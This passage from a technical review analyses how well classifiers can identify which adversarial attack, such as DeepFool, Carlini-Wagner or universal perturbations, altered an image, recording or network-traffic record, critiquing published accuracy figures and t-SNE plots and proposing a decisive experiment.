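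Their method extracts a signature by estimating the original photograph with five *GLOF* (global-local feature) modules in a row. Each module has a convolutional arm, which processes small neighbourhoods of pixels, and an attention arm, which relates distant patches of the image and passes its results to the convolutional arm. A DenseNet121 then identifies the attack from the signature combined with the attacked image. The researchers first trained the extractor alone to reproduce the original photographs, then trained the whole system to identify attacks.

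They compared this system with ordinary image classifiers trained directly on the attacked images:

| Attack classifier | Correct attack (of 13) | Correct family (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 54.61% | 72.34% |
| ResNet152 | 67.03% | 78.48% |
| ResNet101 | 71.03% | 80.38% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.20% | 84.21% |
| GLOF extractor with DenseNet121 | 80.14% | 84.72% |

The extractor raised accuracy on individual attacks by 6.94 percentage points. It also made the system almost six times as large as DenseNet121 alone, but the added size probably does not explain the improvement, because the larger DenseNet201 did no better than DenseNet121. Most of the gain came from local detail. Accuracy was 78.66% with only the convolutional arms and 73.61% with only the attention arms. A classifier with a Wiener filter, a classical way to remove noise, reached 67.55%, so a poor extractor can reduce accuracy.

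The number of modules hardly mattered. One module gave 79.20%, five gave 80.14% and seven gave 79.22%. Differences this small may well be chance variation between training runs.

Recognition of FGSM improved with its budget, from 74.9% at ε = 2 to 94.5% at ε = 16. This may be because larger perturbations are easier to distinguish from reconstruction error. The reconstructions had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.55 decibels, which corresponds to an error of about 6.7 brightness levels per colour value. That is more than three times the change FGSM makes at ε = 2, but less than half the change at ε = 16. By the same measure, DeepFool's average ImageNet perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's tests was about 0.45 levels. The error was probably smaller on faintly attacked images, since the average also covers blurred and noisy ones. Even so, much of a weak attack's signature may be reconstruction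 error, and Ambati and colleagues note that the signatures tend to highlight the object in the photograph.

As in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacks fall into those the classifier recognised easily and those it confused, with more attacks in each group. The classifier recognised Gaussian noise, blur, salt-and-pepper noise and contrast reduction nearly every time, and it easily identified the two universal attacks. The main confusion was among DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini-Wagner, which Ambati and colleagues attribute to how faint and image-specific these perturbations are. The Boundary Attack also scored low, unlike the four corruptions in its family.

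A rough calculation shows how much these confusions could cost. The test set has the same number of images for each attack. If a classifier recognised ten attacks perfectly and guessed among the other three, its accuracy would be:

(10 + 3 × 1/3) / 13 = 84.6%

If the Boundary Attack joined the group it had to guess among, accuracy would be:

(9 + 4 × 1/4) / 13 = 76.9%

The actual figure, 80.14%, lies between the two. This doesn't show that the classifier was guessing among three or four attacks, because it also made mistakes elsewhere, such as on FGSM with small budgets. Even if all its mistakes had been on DeepFool, NewtonFool, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack, it would have recognised those four about 35% of the time on average. Guessing among them would give 25%, so their perturbations must differ in ways that the classifier could partly detect.

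### The family result

The family classifier was 84.72% accurate, but the meaning of that figure depends on how the researchers labelled the corruptions. *PRAT* classifies Gaussian noise, blur and salt-and-pepper noise differently in its text and its summary table, and doesn't specify which version the classifier was trained on.

| Labelling | Gradient-based | Decision-based | Universal | Always answering "gradient-based" |
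|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 attacks | 5 attacks | 2 attacks | 46.2% |
| Summary table | 9 attacks | 2 attacks | 2 attacks | 69.2% |

With the text's labels, the classifier made up about 72% of the difference between this trivial strategy and a perfect score, but only about 50% with the table's labels.

The result looks weak under either labelling. Suppose no classifier could tell apart the images produced by DeepFool, NewtonFool, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack, but every other attack was perfectly recognisable. A family classifier could then label all four "gradient-based" and be wrong only about the Boundary Attack. Its accuracy would be 12/13, or 92.3%, well above the figure Ambati and colleagues report.

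The 13-way classifier's results raise the same puzzle. Each attack belongs to a family, so the classifier's answers can also be scored by family, and mistaking DeepFool for Carlini-Wagner then doesn't count as an error because both are gradient-based. The 13-way classifier was wrong about the attack on 19.86% of the images, while the family classifier was wrong about the family on 15.28%. If the two were equally good at identifying families, more than three quarters of the 13-way classifier's mistakes would have to be between families. That is hard to reconcile with a confusion matrix in which the main confusion is among three gradient-based attacks.

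A more likely explanation is that the family classifier trained less well, perhaps because three broad labels provide less information than 13 specific ones. In that case, a defender who wants to know the family should train a classifier on individual attacks and group its predictions by family. The extractor's 0.51-point advantage on families is also too small to mean much without repeated training runs.

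### What t-SNE plots can show

To examine their attack classifier's confusions, Ambati and colleagues plotted the activations of its last hidden layer with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Universal perturbations form a clear cluster in these plots, while the gradient-based and decision-based families partly overlap. Among individual attacks, the Boundary Attack overlaps the most with others. DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini-Wagner overlap with each other, and the researchers conclude that these three attacks generate similar patterns.

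That conclusion goes further than the plots allow, because of how t-SNE works. It first turns distances in feature space into probabilities of being neighbours. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the features of images i and j, then the probability that i "chooses" j is:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all images other than i. The method sets the width σᵢ separately for each image so that each one has about the same effective number of neighbours, a number called the *perplexity* that the user chooses. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j), and dividing by the number of images, gives one value pᵢⱼ for each pair. The method gives each pair of points in the plot a similar value, qᵢⱼ, which is proportional to 1 / (1 + eᵢⱼ²), where eᵢⱼ is their distance in the plot. It then moves the points around to minimise:

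Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The size of a cluster in the plot is therefore not a reliable measure of its spread in feature space. If an isolated cluster's features were ten times as far apart, each σᵢ would also be ten times as large, and the probabilities would stay the same. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, because images in different clusters have a pᵢⱼ close to zero, so their distance in feature space has almost no influence on the layout. If universal perturbations lie far from every other cluster in a plot, that doesn't show that they differ more from DeepFool's perturbations than DeepFool's differ from FGSM's.

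Overlap in a plot can also be misleading, because attacks that overlap may still be easy to tell apart. The last hidden layer of a DenseNet121 has 1,024 activations. Suppose two attacks produce the same random spread in every activation, with a standard deviation of 1, but one attack also shifts a single activation by 4. A rule that uses only that activation would tell the attacks apart about 98% of the time. But across all the activations, the squared distance between two images from the same attack is typically about 2,048, and the shift adds only 16 for images from different attacks, so a plot based on distances could easily mix the two attacks together.

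The features themselves are another limitation. Training shapes the last hidden layer so that the output layer can separate the labels, which tends to draw together images with the same label. Any attack classifier that works should therefore produce clusters, so they provide little information beyond its accuracy figures. In a classifier trained on families, for example, UAP and UAN share a label, so training tends to group them even if their perturbations look quite different.

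A plot of test images can show which attacks a particular classifier has learned to separate. If DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner overlap in it, the cause may be their perturbations, the extractor, the classifier or the plot itself. Training a new classifier on only the two attacks in question is a better test of whether they can be told apart. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this for a strong version of DeepFool and PGD, the confusion disappeared.

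A t-SNE plot by Dotter and colleagues makes DeepFool look easier to recognise than their accuracy figures do. The plot came from a classifier trained to distinguish combinations of attack and settings for AlexNet. It showed DeepFool's three overshoots mixed together but separate from the other attacks, which they took as a sign that the attack was still recognisable. Yet their three-way classifier for AlexNet recognised only 48% of DeepFool's images on the same dataset. The two classifiers learned different labels, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

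### Speech, time series and network traffic

Later studies outside image recognition find different confusions. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) used eight attacks on a network that identifies people by their voices and kept only the recordings that fooled it. They then trained two attack classifiers directly on these recordings, one with a small ResNet design and one with ECAPA-TDNN, which is common in speaker recognition.

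| Attack | Light ResNet34 | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| FGSM, L2 | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| PGD, L1 | 91.7% | 74.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 85.9% | 84.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| PGD, L2 | 42.1% | 54.0% |
| All attacks | 86.48% | 84.79% |

Both classifiers, ECAPA-TDNN and the ResNet, mainly confused the L1 and L2 versions of PGD. Joshi and colleagues point out that ECAPA-TDNN is better at recognising the L2 version, which they also see in their t-SNE plots. But it is much worse on the L1 version, and its average over the two is 64.2%, against 66.9% for the ResNet. As with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on VGG16, the classifiers seem to have made a similar number of errors overall but split them differently between the two attacks.

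The L1 and L2 versions of PGD are surprisingly hard to tell apart, given that L1 attacks can leave much sparser perturbations than L2 attacks. This may be due to how the L1 attack is implemented. If it divides the whole gradient by its L1 norm, instead of changing only the most influential values, each step has the same direction as an L2 step.

The classifier recognised Carlini-Wagner under L2 fairly well here, with a score of 84.2%, but the test did not include DeepFool, NewtonFool or the Boundary Attack. An attack's score depends on which other attacks the classifier has to choose from, so it is hard to interpret without the full list.

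For time series, Kocal and colleagues used a classifier that combines many decision trees to choose only between two predefined groups of attacks. The first contained FGSM, BIM, AutoPGD and MIM (BIM with momentum), and the second contained DeepFool, ElasticNet and the Boundary Attack. Averaged over six datasets of gestures and other movements, the classifier recognised the first group 92.21% of the time and the second 84.93%. If all seven attacks were equally common, always choosing the first group would be right 57% of the time.

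This result shows that a classifier can learn the division, but not that the attacks fall naturally into these groups. There are 35 ways to split seven attacks into groups of four and three, and the researchers did not compare their split with any of the others. The attacks in the first group ran with a fixed budget of 0.1, so perturbation size alone may account for much of the accuracy. When the researchers raised this budget from 0.01 to 0.2, recognition of the first group rose from 87.26% to 94.34%, in line with the trend for FGSM on ImageNet.

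Judging by figures from an earlier stage of the same system, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack are often easy to tell apart. Before classifying an attack, the system runs a detector that checks for unusual wavelet coefficients, which describe brief changes in a signal. The table shows the share of attacked samples that the detector flagged on four of the datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of labelling flagged samples "Boundary Attack" and the rest "DeepFool", calculated for equal numbers of samples from each attack.

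| Dataset | DeepFool flagged | Boundary Attack flagged | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATOPS | 15.6% | 100% | 92% |
| Cricket | 30.6% | 100% | 85% |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 41.3% | 100% | 79% |
| ERing | 57.0% | 100% | 71% |

The rule would fail on the other two datasets, where the detector flagged nearly every sample from both attacks. But two attacks that Kocal and colleagues put in the same group can leave very different traces. The Boundary Attack may have stopped early here, while its perturbations were still much larger than DeepFool's.

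DeepFool was also easy to tell from other attacks in a study of network traffic. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used eight attacks to alter records of malicious traffic so that a neural network would accept them as normal, and trained another classifier, based on decision trees, to identify the attack. This classifier identified DeepFool, FGSM, PGD and ZOO (which estimates gradients from the model's output scores) with an F1 score of 1.00, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Its F1 scores were 0.93 to 0.95 for HopSkipJump, Carlini-Wagner under L2 and L-infinity, and JSMA, which changes a few influential inputs.

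A classifier can separate DeepFool from Carlini-Wagner almost perfectly on some kinds of data. This may be partly because Alatawi applied the attacks to rescaled numerical features and did not require the results to correspond to real network packets. Tiny differences in the values could then remain, whereas saving an image rounds many of them away.

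## Why minimum-norm attacks overlap and universal perturbations stand apart

Attack classifiers confuse DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack. This could be because the three attacks produce nearly the same perturbation, or because their perturbations differ but are too faint to recover from the attacked image. Both explanations predict confusion, so a confusion matrix can't show which is correct.

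### The shared-target argument

The argument that the perturbations are nearly the same has four steps:

1. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and a converged Boundary Attack all seek the point on the victim model's decision boundary that is nearest to the image.
2. Near a real image, that point is nearly unique.
3. The three attacks therefore produce nearly the same perturbation.
4. No classifier can tell them apart.

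In the four-pixel model, the first three steps hold almost exactly. The conclusion still wouldn't follow, because an attack classifier has to separate all the perturbations one attack produces from all those another produces, not just two perturbations of one image. If every DeepFool perturbation had the same faint trace, a classifier could separate DeepFool from another attack even if their perturbations of each image had a cosine similarity of 0.999. Conversely, if two attacks each chose at random between the same two boundary points, they would disagree on half the images, yet no classifier could separate them.

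The claim about the attacks' aim also needs qualifying. *Revisiting DeepFool*, a 2023 paper, sets two conditions for a minimum-norm perturbation: it must end on the boundary, and it must meet the boundary at right angles. DeepFool's steps only work towards the first. The paper's own attack, SuperDeepFool, alternates these steps with a projection, which replaces the perturbation r with its component along the gradient w at the current point:

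r ← (r · w / ‖w‖²) · w

For example, let u and v be the changes to two inputs, and let the label change where 1 − u − 0.2v − v² reaches zero. DeepFool's first step is (0.96, 0.19), which already crosses the boundary, so the attack stops. The boundary is 0.95 away in that direction. One projection changes the perturbation to (0.80, 0.47), and the boundary is 0.85 away in the new direction. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.79 away.

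A perturbation that meets the boundary at right angles may still not be the shortest. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, point out that if the boundary bends towards the image at its closest point, the radius of curvature there must exceed the distance to the image. DeepFool's result in the earlier two-input example, with boundary 1 − u − v² = 0, fails this test. The attack met the boundary at right angles at (1, 0), a distance of 1 from the image, but the radius of curvature there is 0.5. A closer boundary point must therefore exist, and DeepFool's projection wouldn't find it.

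### How many boundary points are nearly as close

A flat surface has exactly one point nearest to a given image, so the boundary's low curvature is the main evidence that its nearest point is unique. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and significantly curved in only a few. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) uses similar findings to justify replacing the boundary with a flat surface through the end of the smallest L2 perturbation.

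Paiton and colleagues tested this more directly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The table shows the share of images for which the boundary was within a given L2 distance, calculated from the accuracies they report for two ResNet-50 networks.

| Network | Distance | First direction | Second direction | Tenth direction |
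|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 12% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| Hardened | 0.5 | 28% | 7% | 4% |
| Hardened | 1 | 60% | 40% | 19% |

If the only nearby boundary were a single flat surface, the second direction would run parallel to it and never reach it. Yet on the ordinary network, even the tenth direction reached a boundary within 0.25 for 89% of images. The few strongly curved directions may explain this, and so may boundaries with other classes, since Paiton and colleagues found several different wrong labels around the same image.

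They also sampled random directions between the ones they had found, and the boundary was usually close in those directions too. They conclude that the boundary is only slightly farther away throughout a large subspace than at its closest point.

An exact minimum can still be unique, and two attacks that both reached it would produce the same perturbation. But an attack that stops slightly short of the minimum can end up in many directions, some of them at right angles to one another. The repeated Boundary Attack runs described earlier, which settled into two distinct patterns of similar length, are consistent with this. The nearest point is therefore "nearly unique" only for attacks that converge fully, and DeepFool usually doesn't.

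### Perturbations of the same image

In the most relevant published comparison, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on the same 200 ImageNet photographs. They measured the cosine similarity between the resulting perturbations, using only the part of each that lay on the labelled object.

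With a single ResNet-50 as the victim model, the average similarity between different attacks ranged from 0.13 (an angle of about 83 degrees) to 0.31 (about 72 degrees). Even the most similar pair, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, was far from coinciding. These similarities are still much higher than the roughly 0.003 typical of unrelated directions.

Menn and colleagues also averaged each attack's perturbations over 270 networks, which raised the similarity to 0.40–0.58. Adding noisy copies of each photograph raised it further, to 0.43–0.64. They argue that averaging removes noise specific to each network and leaves a faint negative of the object, which lowers the contrast of features that the networks rely on. In a test with 20 possible classes, people identified the object from BIM's averaged perturbation alone 80.7% of the time.

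This common component gives little support to the shared-target argument, because BIM has it too, even though BIM fills a fixed budget and doesn't look for the nearest boundary point. An attack classifier also doesn't receive the averaged perturbations, since each attacked image normally comes from one victim model.

Menn and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with a fixed c of 5 and a confidence κ of 5, so their comparison is not a clean test of minimum-norm attacks.

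Published perturbation lengths suggest a similar gap in direction. Carlini and Wagner reported average lengths for both their own attack and DeepFool. If their perturbations were the shortest possible and the boundary were flat, those averages would put DeepFool's perturbations at an angle of about 69 degrees to theirs on ImageNet and 78 degrees on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's 2% overshoot is far too small to explain the differences in length.

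No published study seems to compare the directions of the perturbations found by DeepFool, a fully converged Carlini-Wagner attack and a converged Boundary Attack on the same images. Brendel and colleagues ran all three attacks on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Carlini and Wagner had used, but they compared only the perturbations' lengths, which can be similar even when the directions are quite different.

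### The weak-signal argument

According to the weak-signal argument, the perturbations differ enough to identify the attack, but the photograph hides the difference. If so, a classifier should succeed when given the true perturbation and do worse when it has to estimate the perturbation from the image.

This explanation is plausible for the ImageNet results of Ambati and colleagues. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the average change was about 0.45 brightness levels for DeepFool and 0.16 for their own attack. Two perturbations of those sizes differ by at most 0.61 levels, whatever their directions, which is less than a tenth of the 6.7-level error in the extractor's reconstructions. An attack classifier could therefore confuse these attacks even if their perturbations had nothing in common.

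The strongest evidence for the weak-signal argument comes from CIFAR-10. Given the true perturbation, Souri and colleagues' classifier recognised both DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner almost every time. Keeping its "DeepFool" answers and changing all others to "Carlini-Wagner" would distinguish these two attacks correctly at least 99% of the time.

With an estimated perturbation, the same rule would be right at least 97% of the time. This figure matters more for the shared-target argument, because REDRL estimates the perturbation from the attacked image alone. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner outputs were therefore separable in practice, at least with these settings on CIFAR-10. The result also limits the weak-signal argument, since a well-trained extractor recovered most of the information that a plain image classifier missed.

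### Overshoot, size and the choice of c

The shared-target argument could still hold if the two attacks reach nearly the same point and the classifier separates them by some remaining difference in how they get there.

DeepFool's overshoot is unlikely to help identify its perturbations, because it makes them only 2% longer, and the distance to the boundary varies far more than that from image to image. Suppose lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 1.65 of the typical length. A classifier that measures only length would then be right just 50.8% of the time. For 99% accuracy, one attack's perturbations would have to be about 11 times as long as the other's. A classifier would do better if it could also estimate the distance to the boundary from the image, but that is much harder.

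The choice of c is a more serious problem. Souri and colleagues used very large values instead of searching for the smallest one that works, which can change both the perturbation's length and where on the boundary the attack ends. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise Carlini-Wagner with a large c, and the minimum-norm version could be much closer to DeepFool. The experiment shows that the attacks are separable as Souri and colleagues ran them, but not that they would be if both converged.

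The evidence from Tiny ImageNet is weaker. Even with the true perturbation, the classifier recognised DeepFool only 64.0% of the time. Its average recognition rate for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner under L2 was 80.2%, well above guessing between the two but far below the near-perfect result on CIFAR-10. The weak-signal argument doesn't explain this, because the classifier was given the perturbation itself.

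DeepFool can be recognised more than 64.0% of the time. In one ablation, Souri and colleagues trained REDRL without the loss that keeps the reconstructed image's label correct. This version recognised DeepFool 93.8% of the time from the attacked image alone, but Carlini-Wagner under L2 only 60.2% of the time. The 64.0% score may therefore partly reflect how the classifier divided its errors among similar attacks, though there may also be some real overlap between the attacks on this dataset.

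### The effect on the victim model's filters

Souri and colleagues also examined what happens inside the victim model. They used *parameter-space saliency*, a method that looks for filters whose weights have unusual gradients on a given image. A filter is a small set of weights that detects one pattern. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in the victim model.
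2. Average the absolute values over each filter k, which gives gₖ.
3. Compare gₖ with its mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ over ordinary validation images. The filter's saliency is |gₖ − μₖ| / σₖ.
4. Sort the filters within each layer from most to least salient, and average the sorted profiles over the test images.

If a filter normally has an average gradient of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an attacked image raises it to 0.05, its saliency is 3. The comparison with ordinary images is needed because early layers tend to have large gradients on every image. Souri and colleagues built the profiles only from images that the victim model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.

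On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, DeepFool affected the early layers most. PGD, the patch attack and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner mostly affected the final layers, while the L-infinity version affected nearly all of them. Souri and colleagues found that each attack had a consistent profile across four network designs, with some differences between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

These profiles are evidence against the shared-target argument. If DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner ended at nearly the same point, the victim model would receive nearly the same input from both, and its weights should have nearly the same gradients. But the profile for Carlini-Wagner under L2 was shaped more like PGD's than DeepFool's, even though PGD uses a different norm and has a different aim.

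However, the profiles could differ because of how far each attack goes past the boundary. With two classes, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. This is 0.5 on the boundary and 0.98 for an attacked image with p = 0.02. Backpropagation multiplies the gradients in every layer by this factor, so a confident misclassification can produce larger gradients even if the perturbation points in the same direction. The large values of c are a possible confounder here too.

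The formula for the profiles takes an absolute value, so an unusually small gradient counts as much as an unusually large one. Sorting hides which filters are involved, so two attacks could affect entirely different filters in the same layer and have identical profiles. A difference between profiles is therefore more informative than a similarity. Since the profiles are averages over many images, they don't show whether a classifier could identify the attack from a single image's saliency.

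### Universal perturbations as a repeated template

A universal perturbation is easier to recognise because the same pattern appears in many training images. Suppose an extractor leaves a random error of 6.7 levels per value, and a universal perturbation changes each of an image's 150,528 values by one level. The pattern is much weaker than the error in any single value, but a classifier that has learned the pattern can multiply the extracted signature by it, value by value, and add up the results. The pattern contributes 150,528 to the sum, while the random errors mostly cancel and typically contribute about 6.7 × √150,528, or 2,600. The pattern's contribution is therefore about 58 times as large as that of the errors.

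In practice the advantage would be smaller, because reconstruction errors cluster around edges and the extractor may remove part of the pattern. But the calculation shows how a pattern can be easy to detect over a whole image even when it can't be detected in any one pixel. DeepFool's perturbations can't be detected this way, because there is no fixed pattern to multiply by.

The pattern is also easy to learn from examples. If 4,000 training images share one universal perturbation, averaging their signatures reduces a random error of 6.7 levels to about 0.1. Averaging DeepFool's signatures would mostly cancel the perturbations along with the errors.

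This also explains why UAP can be easy to distinguish from DeepFool even though Jetley and colleagues describe it as an aggregation of DeepFool perturbations. When UAP adds up many steps, the components they share accumulate, while those that point in unrelated directions partly cancel. The attack classifier receives only the total, which is the same for every image.

A classifier may therefore recognise universal perturbations partly by memorising them. Ambati and colleagues used different photographs for training and testing, but that doesn't guarantee different universal perturbations. It is unclear how many distinct ones their dataset contains and whether the training and test images shared them. The UAP images probably did, because computing a new perturbation for every image would defeat the purpose of a universal attack. UAN's generator, however, can make a new perturbation with little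 computation, since it needs only new random numbers.

If the images did share perturbations, the high accuracy may not carry over to new perturbations. Two UAP perturbations for the same network can be almost at right angles, so a template learned from one would match the other poorly. However, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* found that different images share the directions in which the boundary curves, and universal perturbations appear to exploit such directions. A classifier trained on several universal perturbations for one victim model could still recognise a new one for that model by learning these directions or the patterns' common texture.

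An attack classifier might also recognise universal perturbations easily just because they are large. The original UAP experiments allowed changes of up to 10 brightness levels, many times DeepFool's average on ImageNet.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would run DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack on the same images and victim model. Carlini-Wagner would use κ = 0 and search for the smallest working c, and the Boundary Attack would run until its perturbations stopped shrinking. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets can bias comparisons of attacks, so the experiment should also run each attack in a second implementation.

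The experiment would then proceed as follows:

1. Measure the length of each perturbation and the angle between every pair made for the same image.
2. Find where each perturbation first crosses the boundary, and end all of them 2% beyond that point. This removes differences in overshoot and confidence.
3. Make a second set in which all perturbations of an image have the same L2 length. This removes size as a clue, although some may no longer fool the victim model.
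4. For each pair of attacks, train one classifier on true perturbations, one on estimated perturbations and one on attacked images, with and without rounding to whole brightness levels.
5. Repeat the test with all perturbations enlarged by the same factor.

All versions of a photograph must go in the same set, either training or test. As a control, a classifier should also be trained to distinguish two sets of Carlini-Wagner runs that differ only in their random starting points. Its accuracy should be close to 50%, and clearly higher accuracy would indicate a flaw in the setup. With 10,000 independent test images, the standard error would be about half a percentage point.

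The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Angles between attacks | True perturbations | Estimated perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared target | Small | Near 50% after matching | Near 50% |
| Weak signal | Can be large | High even after matching | Low, but higher when enlarged |
| Leftover size or overshoot | Can be small | High before matching, near 50% after | Depends on how well size survives extraction |
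| Poorly trained attack classifier in earlier studies | Can be large | High | High |

Repeating the experiment on a hardened victim model would be useful. Patil and colleagues expect perturbations under different norms to align better where the decision boundary has low curvature, and Paiton and colleagues confirm that adversarial training flattens it. If different attacks under one norm also align better there, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner should be harder to tell apart on the hardened model, even from their true perturbations.

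The classifier should be tested on universal perturbations it never saw in training. Two further tests could show whether it recognises these perturbations by their repetition or by their texture. The first would add a PGD perturbation made for one photograph to thousands of others. That perturbation would rarely fool the victim model there, but if the classifier recognised it as easily as UAP, repetition alone would be enough to make a perturbation easy to recognise. The second would use UAN's generator to give every photograph its own universal perturbation, the same size as the PGD perturbations in the comparison. If the classifier still recognised UAN easily, it must have learned something that universal perturbations have in common, and not just one fixed pattern.

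## Other victim models, unseen attacks and what cannot be inferred

In most of the tests described so far, an attack classifier's training and test images came from the same attacks on the same victim models. In practice, a defender would also face victim models and attacks missing from the training data.

### New victim models

Ambati and colleagues split their dataset of 13 attacks by victim model and trained a separate attack classifier on each part. The table compares their method with a DenseNet121 that received the attacked images directly. Random guessing would be right 7.7% of the time.

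| Attack classifier | Victim model in training | Tested on ResNet50 | Tested on DenseNet121 | Tested on InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With extractor | ResNet50 | 75.4% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| With extractor | DenseNet121 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 67.4% |
| With extractor | InceptionV3 | 70.0% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| DenseNet121 alone | ResNet50 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 58.5% |
| DenseNet121 alone | DenseNet121 | 55.8% | 73.7% | 53.8% |
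| DenseNet121 alone | InceptionV3 | 63.3% | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the extractor, accuracy averaged 74.3% on the victim model used in training and 70.2% on the other two. Without it, the averages were 71.1% and 60.9%. The extractor added about 3 points on the familiar victim model and about 9 on the new ones, and this difference is a better argument for using it than its results on the full dataset.

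The drop is small partly because the four simple corruptions make up almost a third of the test images and should be about as easy to recognise on any network. If the classifier with the extractor always recognised them, its average accuracy on the other nine attacks fell from about 63% to 57%. All three victim models are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a very different design.

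Attacked recordings, like attacked images, contain information about the victim model. Joshi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four speaker-recognition networks an attacker had targeted, and it was right 72.3% of the time. It did best on ECAPA-TDNN, probably because the other three networks are all variants of ResNet34.

### Naming the attack, the victim model and the settings

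In *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the attack, its setting and the victim model together. They ran FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner on MNIST and ImageNet against five victim models: InceptionV3, ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19. They used 20 settings per attack, varying the budget ε from 10 to 200 brightness levels for FGSM and PGD, and the confidence κ from 5 to 100 for Carlini-Wagner. Each pairing of attack and victim model had 3,200 training images and 400 test images.

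They first gave every combination its own label, 300 in total. The table shows how often the classifier got the whole combination right. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time.

| Attack | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| PGD | 80.9% | 63.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Average | 64.2% | 61.2% |

Most of the errors must concern the settings, since a classifier that identified only the attack and the victim model averaged 97.9% on ImageNet. FGSM's budget is easy to read from the two spikes in its histogram. The confidence κ is harder to infer, probably because the perturbation needed to reach a given κ differs from image to image.

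In Guo and colleagues' results, the choice of attacks seems to affect accuracy more than the number of labels does, although they attribute the low average to the number of labels, which grows with every added attack or victim model. On ImageNet, with three victim models and therefore 120 labels, accuracy was 84.1% for FGSM and PGD but 48.0% for PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which is lower than the 61.2% for all 300 labels.

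Their alternative is a network with three separate outputs. One branch processes the attacked image directly. The other estimates how the attack changed the image's features in a pretrained network. The combined features go to one layer that names the attack, one that names the victim model and one that estimates the setting as a number. The last layer also receives the scores for each attack, because a setting of 50 means something different for FGSM than for Carlini-Wagner. Training minimises:

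Lₛ / (2σ₁²) + Lₐ / σ₂² + Lᵥ / σ₃² + log σ₁ + log σ₂ + log σ₃

Here Lₛ is the squared error of the setting, and Lₐ and Lᵥ are the cross-entropy losses for the attack and the victim model. The network learns the three values of σ during training. Raising one of them gives that task less weight, but the logarithm adds a penalty that stops it from growing without limit. In an ablation on ImageNet, accuracy in identifying the victim model was 70.8% when the losses were simply added and 96.0% with the learned weights. The squared error probably dominated the plain sum, since an error of 8 in the setting contributes 64, while a cross-entropy loss is usually around 1 or less.

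The full system correctly identified the attack on 99.8% of ImageNet images and the victim model on 97.8%. Its root-mean-square error in predicting the attack's setting was 6.8, compared with about 50 for always guessing the middle setting of the correct attack. With clean images added as an extra class, accuracy stayed at 99.8% for attacks and fell to 96.4% for victim models.

These results come from unusually large perturbations. For FGSM and PGD, 19 of the 20 budgets exceed 16 levels, the largest budget that Ambati and colleagues used. The high values of κ also make the Carlini-Wagner perturbations much larger than the minimum needed to fool the victim model, and the test didn't include DeepFool or the Boundary Attack. It therefore provides little evidence on whether a classifier can tell faint minimum-norm attacks apart.

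A classifier trained on five victim models can't identify a sixth. Yao and colleagues instead predict properties such as kernel size and weight sparsity, which could in principle describe a network missing from the training data.

### Speech and text

Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, ran eight attacks with randomly drawn settings on a network that identifies speakers. Their attack classifier reduces each recording to ten numbers, then labels it as clean or as one of the eight attacks. It was right 90.2% of the time. The table shows where it did worst.

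| True attack | Recognised | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 42.7% | PGD, L1 (46.5%) |
| PGD, L-infinity | 74.6% | Iterative FGSM (12.5%) |
| Iterative FGSM | 82.4% | PGD, L-infinity (10.9%) |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 82.9% | Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity (11.4%) |

Most of these mistakes are between versions of the same algorithm. Iterative FGSM, for example, differs from PGD under L-infinity only in its starting point. On images, the main confusion is between different algorithms that all look for a small change. The speech experiments included only one of those algorithms, Carlini-Wagner, so they can't show whether the same confusion occurs in speech.

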